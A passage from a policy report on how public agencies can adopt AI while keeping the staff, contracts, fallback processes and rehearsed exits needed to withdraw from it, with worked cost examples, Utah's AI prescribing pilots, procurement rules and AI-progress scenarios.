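That is 7.2 more than full adoption, and nearly as much as waiting was worth when it was informative. A free exit from the pilot would add only 1.8. An agency can therefore reasonably make a small irreversible commitment if it is informative enough.

### Two economic models of adoption

Economists who have modelled the adoption of AI disagree about whether society learns by waiting or by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. They conclude that a sector should adopt when

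αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is the immediate gain. The bracket on the right is what a trapped sector would lose, which is the output of the old technology plus the damage δ from the new one beyond what it produces. Both are summed over all future years and discounted at rate ρ, with g_O and g_N as the growth rates of the old and new technologies. The formula multiplies this loss by the probability μ that a disaster is coming, the rate λ at which it would arrive and the probability η that the sector could not switch back. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

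Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a new technology that has a 20% chance of leading to disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage of one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. By their formula, the faster-growing technology should reach its first sectors sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18. It should reach its last sectors later because more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and a short delay matters little when the long-run gains are so large.

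The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. They conclude that adoption should be slow because they assume that the damage would exceed the technology's benefits, that some sectors would be unable to stop using the technology, and that society learns about the danger over time regardless of how much it uses the technology. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth justifies faster but still gradual adoption. Faster adoption can also be best if regulation prevents misuse.

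In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen. Taxes have to vary by sector if the firms that would cause the most public harm would suffer little of it themselves.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption about learning. Some harms may appear only when AI is in use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If the AI is harmful, the planner's chance of finding out after the first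 period equals the share of full adoption in that period, so adopting at half scale gives a 50% chance.

Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if the AI is harmful, damage of 30, and that the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. For one period alone, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 33%. With two periods and a free exit, the planner should adopt fully at any chance up to about 49%, accepting an expected loss at first in order to learn. Without an exit, full adoption is best only up to about 21%. Between there and about 37% the planner should start on a smaller scale, and above that not at all. (These figures come from the model's payoffs, which two of the thresholds printed in the January 2024 draft do not match.)

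Gans acknowledges that the case for speed is much weaker when adoption is irreversible, although Gans is sometimes read as making that case in general. In both models, the difficulty of withdrawal is also a property of the technology, but the benefits agency partly controls it by deciding how many caseworkers to keep.

### When a pilot misleads

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), written for general readers, recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited. But in Gans's own model, if the chance of noticing harm equals the scale of adoption, a pilot of a bad system at one-tenth of full scale will reveal no harm nine times out of ten.

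The benefits agency can work out how informative its pilot has to be. Let q be the chance that the pilot exposes a bad system. If it does, the agency loses 6, and if it doesn't, the agency extends the system to every claim and loses 60. The pilot is then worth

1 + 28 − 0.3 × [6q + 60(1 − q)] = 11 + 16.2q

This gives 27.2 if the pilot always exposes a bad system, but 12.6 if it does so one time in ten. The pilot is worth more than full adoption only if q, the chance that it exposes a bad system, is above about 56%. Under Gans's assumption about learning, the best irreversible start would cover 78% of claims and be worth 20.9, only slightly more than adopting everywhere at once.

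The table shows how much the agency's best choice depends on the way it learns. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What exposes a bad system | Wait | One-tenth pilot, no exit | Full adoption, no exit | Full adoption, free exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 28 | 27.2 | 20 | 38 |
| Any use, even a small pilot | 10 | 27.2 | 20 | 38 |
| Use, with a chance equal to its scale | 10 | 12.6 | 20 | 38 |

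Whether a pilot reveals a harm depends on the type of harm as well as the pilot's size. One claim in ten is 10,000 claims a month, so an error that affects one claim in a thousand would occur about ten times a month, and the agency would find it if someone checked the decisions. Harms that depend on scale are harder to find in a pilot. Fraudsters have little reason to study a system that decides a tenth of claims, and the appeals tribunal could handle a tenth of the wrongful refusals but be overwhelmed by all of them.

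A pilot is likely to miss the harm of dependence. During the pilot, the agency would still have at least 450 caseworkers to handle unusual cases and notice mistakes, so it would learn nothing about how the system performs once they have gone. It also couldn't learn what happens when every neighbouring agency has automated and there is nobody left to hire. A longer pilot can reveal slow harms such as fading skill, but not these. The agency could test for some of them by running one office with as few caseworkers as it eventually plans to have, while the other offices can still step in if it fails.

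### The cost of delay

Delaying a better AI system can also cause irreversible harm, so officials need to weigh the harms of waiting as well as those of adopting. If the system would have cut a claimant's wait from 30 days to one, and the claimant loses their home during those weeks, adopting it the next year doesn't undo the loss. Similarly, a patient could die from a mistake that a medical AI system would have caught.

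Adopting late can also reduce what the system is worth. In the agency's example, waiting was worth 28 because a good system would still bring the full 40 later. If the delay cut that 40 to less than about 28.6, waiting would be worth less than the 20 from adopting at once. A company could easily lose that much if rivals signed up its customers while it waited, and states that fear falling behind others make the same argument about national power. A benefits agency faces less of this risk because its claimants cannot go elsewhere.

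Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage inventors. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after manufacturers faced the prospect of wider legal liability. The fall is evidence that inventors respond to such risks, but it doesn't show how many patients went without a useful implant. Rules can also be hard to undo. *Radical Optionality* describes a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which governments that act too early may lock in badly designed rules. A ban that expires unless the legislature renews it is a smaller commitment than a permanent one.

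These are good reasons to put a figure on delay, which will sometimes be decisive. The agency's example sets the loss from delay at 10 and the loss from a bad system with no exit at 60, but those numbers could be reversed for a service in which people die while waiting. Officials who argue for waiting should also be able to say what they expect to learn, from whom and by when. If they cannot, they are in the case where waiting was worth 10. Those who argue for speed should say who suffers from the delay, because a pilot could serve those people first.

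### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, at prices from $4.99 a month and with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The company's chief executive argues that the system can give treatment within minutes to people who would otherwise face long waits or go without, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

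The commitment is small in several ways. The system treats only adults with mild or moderate acne and can choose only from approved topical treatments. In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. In the third, physicians review a sample each week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians approve each prescription, and less frequent checks later, with weekly reviews in the second stage and a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions in the third.

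The stages test safety. To move beyond full review, Nolla's system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block a prescription. The office says a company that misses a benchmark does not advance. But Nolla already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, so the 95% requirement may be easy to meet. Agreement with physicians also doesn't measure whether patients get better.

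The early stages include too few patients to detect rare harms reliably. If the system seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, there would be a 55% chance that none of the first 600 patients was harmed. This matters less for acne creams than it would for stronger drugs. Utah's office has a sensible rule of being less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

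An earlier Utah pilot set a benchmark that could miss problems with less common drugs. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and its system could at first qualify for less supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, even if very few were for those drugs. The office now requires 250 for each group of medications.

Doctronic's pilot also led to a dispute about when to stop. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it, partly because they feared that the AI would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill, and noted that it could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This is a good answer for the first stage, when the state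 had committed itself to little and was still learning, but a weaker one for the last stage, when physicians would check only a random sample of refills.

Utah has protected its ability to withdraw from Nolla's pilot, at least on paper. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months. The office can extend it up to twice, by a year each time, and can end it at any time for any reason. After a critical failure, a data breach or severe harm to a patient, the AI must stop prescribing by itself and physicians must go back to reviewing everything. For now, withdrawal would probably be easy in practice too, because Utah's doctors still treat acne and the pilot has few patients.

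However, the office's published criteria for advancing do not include a test of whether physicians could take the work back. Suppose Nolla's system reaches the third stage and issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, of which physicians check 100. After a serious failure, physicians would have to review all 1,000. If two had to approve each one, as at the start, they would do 2,000 reviews a month instead of 100. The company might have enough physicians on call, or it might have let them go when the reviews became less frequent. Utah could find out by ordering an unannounced week of full review before each expansion and measuring how long patients wait.

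It may need that capacity at a time it does not choose. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval. If a federal regulator decided it was one and ordered the service to stop, Utah's staged plan would not delay the order.

A week of full review would still not show what happens if AI prescribing becomes normal. Nolla hopes to take over routine cases so that dermatologists can concentrate on patients with more serious conditions, including those at risk of skin cancer. If that works across Utah for ten years, new doctors may see few ordinary acne cases, and clinics may no longer have appointments for them. A pilot with 600 patients cannot test for this, so after it ends, the state would have to keep checking how many doctors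 still treat acne.

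## Keeping the means to withdraw

Utah can end its acne pilot at any time, but it will also need doctors who can take the work back. An organisation that wants to be able to withdraw from an AI system has to maintain the staff, data and procedures it would need to do so, starting while the system is working well. The safeguards below are listed in the order the benefits agency would arrange them. The early ones are fairly cheap and mostly reduce supplier dependence. Reducing functional dependence costs more, because it usually requires staff the agency must pay every month.

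### A record of where AI is used

The agency first needs a list of the tasks that rely on AI. Each entry should give the model and its supplier, the other systems that use the model's output, the date the supplier plans to retire the model, and how staff would do the task without it. Keeping the list takes part of a few people's time. The agency can't tell which other safeguards it needs without the list, though the list itself doesn't reduce dependence.

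US federal agencies already publish inventories of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used them to show that adoption has accelerated, though a handful of large agencies account for most of it. Because a chatbot that drafts emails and a system that decides every claim each count as one use, a count of uses doesn't show which ones an agency could do without.

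Records fail mainly by leaving out some uses of AI. An agency may buy a document tool for another purpose and get AI with it, or use software that a contractor wrote with AI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that nobody can readily identify code written with Anthropic's Claude Code after the fact, and that checking every third-party component would be effectively impossible. The agency therefore has to record the use of AI when the code is written.

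To find omissions, the agency can compare the list with its invoices and its network traffic to AI companies. It can then block that traffic in a test copy of its systems and see what stops working. Prashant Puri, who runs the marketing firm AdLift, suggests a similar question in exchange4media's *Anthropic restrictions expose a new risk* (2026): "If our primary AI provider went away tomorrow, what breaks?"

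### Contract terms on data and transition

The agency should settle its exit rights before it signs a contract, while suppliers are still competing for its business. A clause that GSA issued in September 2026 is a useful template. It covers federal purchases of large language models and of products in which such a model is a material feature. The clause took effect on 19 October and overrides any conflicting supplier terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may suspend use of the model at any time.

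In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the consultant Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy several of the clause's terms. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The agency may run its own tests on the system as its staff use it. If the contractor finds that a change has made the model less accurate or weakened its safeguards, it must tell the agency within seven days.

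These terms help, but 30 days is short for an agency whose engineers took four months to adapt to the last update, and "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. If another company owns the model, the contractor need only pass on news of its retirement within five business days and do its best to provide access to the successor. Zava gives a current example of how much notice to expect. On 30 September, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet model on 30 November. OpenAI had scheduled its model evaluation tools to close on the same day, so a customer who relied on them to test a replacement would have lost them as the old model was retired.

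The clause also requires the contractor to delete government data permanently when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The deletion extends to custom work such as fine-tuned models and search indexes. Deletion protects claimants' privacy, but it could destroy material the agency needs for its next system. Before allowing it, the agency should export its data, rules and test results, and check that another system can read them.

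Compensation is unlikely to cover the cost of leaving. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the clause caps the supplier's liability for decommissioning at 25% of the order. The benefits agency pays $1.2 million a year for its AI, so on a one-year order it could recover at most $300,000. Even if the clause counted caseworkers' salaries as a decommissioning cost, that would pay 400 of them for only four or five days.

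Suppliers thought earlier drafts asked too much of them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments on the June version. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency lacked authority to make a government-wide rule and that a platform provider cannot answer for another company's model. Nvidia objected that the publishers of open models, who may never handle government data, could not meet the obligations and would be shut out. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, warned that the wording could discourage its members from adopting AI. Some companies said they might have to sell to the government by other routes.

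GSA made several concessions. The June draft already capped liability and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause extends obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data. Even so, the head of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that parts of the clause could still make it harder for technology companies to enter the public market.

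The suppliers are right that a contractor can't keep a model running after its owner has retired it. But when the contractor declines that risk, it stays with the agency, which has to provide for it in some other way. Strict terms can also backfire if they leave the agency with only one willing bidder.

No contract would have kept Anthropic's Fable 5 available after the government's order in June 2026. In less extreme cases, the agency can check its rights by using them during the pilot. For example, it could request a full export and give it to engineers who have never worked with the supplier.

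### A second supplier

A second supplier protects the agency if the first one fails, raises its prices or loses permission to operate. Sending a tenth of claims to a rival that also charges $1 a claim would not raise the cost of running the models, but the agency would have to pay more for engineering, a second set of approvals and monitoring a second model. The US National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models so that it can trust what they produce, one of its officials said at a conference in October.

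An organization can use several models and still be unable to move work between them. Siddhant Sethi of the marketing agency White Rivers Media told exchange4media that most companies are "model-polygamous, not model-portable". They may use one model for writing and another for analysis, with instructions and checks built around each, so that neither can take over the other's work. The benefits agency would have this problem if it used one model to decide claims and another to answer the telephone.

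A second supplier can also fail because it is less independent than it looks. Two products may run on the same model or in the same company's data centres. If the first supplier has an outage, its other customers may all turn to the second at once. The agency can check portability by repeating the earlier test with a rival model every month, without special preparation. To find shared weaknesses, it has to ask both suppliers which models and data centres they use, and how much extra work they have contracted to accept in an emergency.

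Another option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so no supplier can switch it off remotely. Nvidia and more than 230 other companies signed a letter arguing that such models help users avoid lock-in, although many of the signatories have a commercial interest in them. In FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026), Christopher Marcum, a former White House policy official, blames vendor lock-in for the weaknesses that a recent Microsoft outage exposed. An agency that runs its own model needs hardware and engineers to maintain it, and may have to accept a less capable model. GSA's clause also complicates the choice for federal buyers. It does not require contractors to pass its rules on foreign control down to fully open models, which publish their code and training data, but it makes no such exception for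 models that publish only their weights.

Some organisations don't need a second supplier. A firm that can manage without its chatbot for three weeks, for example, may reasonably decide not to pay for one. Prabhvir Sahmey, who founded the consultancy Stratpulse Labs, told exchange4media that language models were not yet critical enough to most businesses for the loss of one to cause widespread disruption.

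### A fallback process

To address functional dependence, the agency needs a way to decide claims without any AI model. It might use fixed rules for straightforward renewals, such as continuing a payment if the claimant's income and address have not changed. Caseworkers could then focus on new and disputed claims, starting with those from people at risk of losing their homes. This process would be slower and cruder than the AI, but it could still meet the agency's minimum.

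Fixed rules are cheap to run, but someone has to update them whenever the law changes. Otherwise they will fail as the caseworkers' manual did when nobody maintained it. They also fail if they depend on the AI system they are meant to replace, such as when the only copy of a claimant's income is in the supplier's database. Running last month's claims through the rules would reveal both faults, provided that engineers disconnect the supplier's system first and a specialist checks a sample of the decisions.

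The agency should be wary of a fallback that pays everyone now and checks later. It would clear the queue quickly, but overpaid claimants might have to repay money they had already spent, as many families did in the Dutch childcare scandal.

### Retained staff

Suppose the AI stops without warning. The agency still has the 400 vacant posts in its budget, so it can recruit in three months and train the recruits in another six, using outside trainers where it has too few of its own. With 100 caseworkers, the backlog would again grow by 80,000 claims a month, reaching 720,000 after nine months. With 200, it would grow by 60,000 a month and reach 540,000.

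Restoring the old staff of 500 only stops the backlog from growing. If they decided claims in order of arrival, a new claim would wait about 7.2 months in the first case, with a backlog of 720,000 claims, and 5.4 months in the second, with 540,000. Clearing the backlog within a year would take another 300 people in the first case and 225 in the second. At $5,000 a month each, they would cost $18 million and $13.5 million respectively.

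Keeping the extra 100 caseworkers costs $6 million a year, a quarter of what the agency saves in salaries by cutting 400. They save the agency money only if the AI fails, when they reduce the cost of clearing the backlog by $4.5 million. Even if the AI fails once a year, the extra staff don't pay for themselves on the agency's own budget.

The comparison changes if the agency counts the harm to claimants. After a sudden loss, the extra 100 caseworkers would spare claimants a total of about 1.9 million months of waiting over the nine months of retraining and a year of clearing the backlog. If the agency values each of those months at $100, the extra staff are worth their cost when the chance of a sudden loss is above about 3% a year. At $20 a month, the chance would have to be above 14%. The extra caseworkers can also handle appeals and check the AI's decisions before any loss, so their true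 cost is below $6 million.

Retaining staff helps more if there are no outside trainers. Two hundred caseworkers who can each train two people could train all 300 recruits at once. One hundred could train only 200, so the agency would need a second six-month round of training, and its backlog would reach 960,000.

Two cheaper measures also make a large difference. The first is to agree with the finance ministry in advance that the agency may refill the 400 posts if the system fails. Without that agreement, if the agency had abolished the posts and needed six months to get a new budget, another 480,000 claims would pile up. The second is the set of fixed rules. If each month the agency could use them to decide the 30,000 simplest claims, and the 100 caseworkers decided 150 harder ones each, the backlog after nine months would be 495,000, smaller than with 200 caseworkers and no rules.

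Retained staff are as tempting to cut as the idle contact centre described earlier. The agency can use a headcount to check that they are still employed, but it also has to check what they are doing, because an office may have reassigned them to other work.

Some officials think their departments can no longer supervise AI. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports on a conference in October 2026 where Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back. The agents would have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and would run without a person in the loop only on well-analysed and continuously monitored networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at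 US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the conference, comparing AI to a gun given to a child.

The controls that Rojas described can stop an agent from reading files it shouldn't. They are less useful against wrongful refusals, because a benefits system can wrongly refuse a claim without exceeding its privileges. A department with too few people to review an AI system's decisions probably also has too few to make those decisions itself. One official's remarks at a conference don't establish that the whole department is in this position, but they suggest that an inspector should ask what the department would do if its agents stopped working.

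### Expertise in what the agency is buying

Caseworkers can keep claims moving, but the agency also needs people who understand the technology well enough to judge a vendor's promises. Mullins (2026) argues in *From Customer to Hostage* that the US government has become cripplingly reliant on vendors because it buys technology as if it were office furniture and treats its own role as unimportant.

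Mullins's main example is a logistics system that the US Air Force began buying from Oracle and the Computer Sciences Corporation in 2004. The Air Force cancelled it after eight years and $1 billion. A Senate report blamed the Air Force for ignoring practices that worked in the private sector. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, concluded that the people in charge "had insufficient expertise in what they were buying". It added that possibly nobody in the world knew how long such a large system would take or what it would cost. Better-informed officials might have bought something smaller, but even they might not have made the original plan work.

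Mullins also cites a 2007 McKinsey study in which the best-performing banks outsourced selectively and spent less on outsourced technology than other banks. The finding fits the argument, though well-run banks may simply be better at both banking and technology.

Toh and Mullins apply the argument to military AI. They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee the most important parts of its AI infrastructure, particularly the data systems that models work on. They accept that the government would still buy commercial technology, and that building up its own expertise would bring inefficiencies and upfront costs. The benefits agency could do the equivalent by owning its claims database and employing engineers who can connect a new model to it. This would reduce supplier dependence, but it would reduce functional dependence only if those engineers also maintained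 the fixed rules.

Governments can lose such expertise much faster than they build it. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential* reports that, within about a month in early 2025, more than 20 technical staff resigned from the US Digital Service and the government fired another 40. The government also dismissed everyone at 18F, a team within GSA that had helped agencies build cheaper and more flexible systems. According to VKTR, the Government Accountability Office found that the tax service lost 63 AI employees in 2025 and had no formal plan for identifying the gaps they left.

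An agency may not notice that it has lost in-house expertise, because suppliers' consultants do the work of the staff who left. It can check what expertise remains by asking its own staff to estimate the price and duration of the next upgrade before they see the supplier's bid, and then to explain any large difference.

### Regular work without AI

Retained staff help only if they can still do the job without the AI. In the earlier example, a caseworker's unaided pace fell from 10 claims a day to 6 after a period with the AI. If that happened to everyone, 200 retained caseworkers would decide 24,000 claims a month instead of 40,000, and the backlog after nine months would be 684,000. With only 100 caseworkers who had kept their skill, it would be 720,000, which is only slightly worse. The agency would spend $6 million a year on extra staff and lose most of the benefit.

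The agency could prevent some of this by having all 200 caseworkers spend a fifth of their time deciding claims without AI. At their old pace, they would decide 8,000 claims a month in that time, which would cost $2.4 million a year in salaries. The simulations by Park and colleagues suggest that a fifth may not be enough, so the agency should adjust the share according to how well caseworkers do.

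Part of this spending can also help the agency check the AI. If the agency picks the 8,000 claims at random and hides the AI's answers, it gets a steady sample of independent decisions to compare with the AI's. Where the two disagree, a specialist can find out which was wrong. The comparison could expose a fault in the AI that routine monitoring would miss.

Practice fails when it becomes a formality. Staff may choose easy claims, consult a chatbot on their phones or postpone the work whenever the office is busy. A timesheet would show the same hours in every case, so speed, accuracy and the number of difficult claims each caseworker finishes are better measures.

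### A rehearsed withdrawal

The final safeguard is to rehearse withdrawal by switching the AI off and seeing whether the other safeguards work together. A rehearsal can reveal problems that separate tests miss, such as two offices planning to borrow the same 20 caseworkers.

To rehearse a withdrawal, the benefits agency could switch the AI off for a month in one of ten equal regions, where 10,000 claims would arrive in that time. It should assign 20 caseworkers to the region, because in a real withdrawal its 200 caseworkers would have to serve all ten. They would decide 4,000 claims and leave 6,000 waiting. Sending 50 caseworkers, enough to decide every claim, would hide that shortfall. The agency could exempt urgent claims from the start and have the AI decide the 6,000 at the end of the month. Some claimants would still be paid up to a month late, so the agency should choose the region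 and season carefully.

The agency should also use the month to start training a few recruits, because its estimate of withdrawal time depends heavily on how fast people learn. It should give the region's managers little warning. With three months' notice, they could clear the queue, cancel leave and borrow the best staff, and the rehearsal would measure their preparation. Comparing the month's overtime and borrowed staff with a normal month's would show whether they had prepared this way.

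There is little public evidence that organisations can carry out their exit plans. Financial regulators require firms to test such plans but not to publish the results. The best-documented cases are the forced withdrawals of 2026, in which customers mostly switched to another model. An organisation would provide much stronger evidence than any written plan if it gave a large volume of AI decisions back to people in a rehearsal and published how many they got right.

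### What current rules require

Most existing rules deal with leaving a supplier, and the strictest apply to finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting their business or harming their customers. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed exit", which follows a supplier's failure or insolvency. The distinction is useful outside finance too, since the agency's backlog arises only in a stressed exit.

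| Rule | Whom it binds | Main requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, since January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | Documented and tested exit plans for technology services that support critical functions | A firm could comply by moving to another AI supplier |
| Prudential Regulation Authority's SS2/21, since March 2022 | UK banks and insurers | Tested plans for planned and stressed exits from important outsourcing contracts | The form that the exit takes |
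| EU Data Act, since September 2025 | Cloud providers with customers in the EU | No more than two months' notice to switch, then usually a transition of up to 30 days; no switching charges from 12 January 2027 | Adapting software to a new model's behaviour |
| US memorandum M-25-22, April 2025 | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Contract terms that guard against lock-in, including portable data and models, knowledge transfer and clear pricing | Whether staff could do the work |
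| GSA's AI clause, since October 2026 | Contractors whose GSA contracts include it | Side-by-side access to a new model, notice of harmful changes and deletion of data | Models that another company retires |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 for uses such as public benefits | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A design that lets people override the system's decisions and stop it safely | Who does the work after it stops |
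| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Procedures for phasing systems out safely, and named people responsible for switching them off | Whether an organisation follows it |

GSA drew up its clause under the US memorandum M-25-22, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The memorandum sets out what agencies should seek, and the clause turns part of it into obligations for suppliers. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so an official should check whether a particular contract contains it.

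The AI Act comes closest to dealing with functional dependence. Besides the design requirements in Article 14, it will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that decide claims for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, an agency could comply by appointing a few well-trained supervisors, without keeping enough caseworkers to take over if the supervisors stopped the system.

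A US state benefits agency would probably fall outside all the binding rules in the table. It could still adopt their best provisions, starting with DORA's requirement to test the exit plan, and set a minimum number of claims that its staff must be able to decide without AI.

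## Drawing up a set of possible futures

The number of caseworkers the benefits agency should keep depends on things it cannot know, such as what AI will be able to do in 2030, who will sell it and how many people will still know how to decide a claim. The agency can still plan by drawing up several scenarios. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans, not as a forecast.

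### Why informed people disagree about the pace of AI

Experts disagree even about how fast AI is improving now. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not account for the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of it.

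Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), however, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed its new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

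Both findings could be true, since they describe different companies and rest on different internal measures, but both are uncertain. METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

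Google's position is also hard to determine. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). This may be consistent with Google's position weeks earlier, although it sounds like a reversal. AI could be doing a large share of the research while progress stays on its old trend, if each advance takes more work to find than the last.

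People can also read the same data differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These differences grow over a planning period. If AI keeps to its old pace, the four years to the end of 2030 will bring four years' worth of progress. At twice that pace, they will bring eight years' worth, and at the low and high ends of METR's range, they will bring 4.4 and 11.6 years' worth.

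Progress could be faster still if the acceleration leads to further acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.) Cotra first assumes that better software and more computing power each contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with computing power growing no faster, requires software to contribute three. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of each. Tripling software progress with the same computing power for experiments therefore takes nine times the labour.

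Cotra's range for this figure is four to nine, or roughly ten after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. If better AI keeps making researchers faster, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Squaring makes the number large and also sensitive to the starting figure. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same steps give a little over three before the allowance. An official cannot settle this argument, and a plan for 2030 shouldn't depend on its outcome.

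### How the UK government built its scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, is a good example of how to plan for several outcomes. It updates scenarios the office drew up in 2023. Both sets start from "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are very hard to predict.

The 2026 set uses six variables: how capable AI becomes, how widely the best models are distributed, how secure and controllable they are, how far people adopt them, how many workers they displace, and how well countries cooperate. The office scores each from 1, the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, to 5, the highest. Even a 1 for capability therefore means AI substantially better than that of early 2026.

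In 2023 the team had five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It checked each outcome against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent. This goes quickly because ruling out one pair of outcomes removes all eight combinations that contain it. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the exercise.

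Planners can easily remove too many futures at the elimination stage. Suppose the benefits agency lists "AI still decides unusual claims badly" and "no experienced caseworkers are available to hire" as possible outcomes. These could occur together, because agencies might let their caseworkers go before discovering that the AI is bad, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests. If planners rule out the combination because they assume agencies would keep their caseworkers if the AI were bad, they will strike out the future the agency most needs to prepare for.

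The 2026 team kept the approach but made labour displacement a separate uncertainty. It had previously been part of the adoption uncertainty, which blurred the difference between using AI widely and replacing people with it.

### The five scenarios and what dependence looks like in them

AI capability slows down in the first two scenarios, continues on its trend in the next two and takes off in the last. A high score for distribution means many companies and countries have access to leading models.

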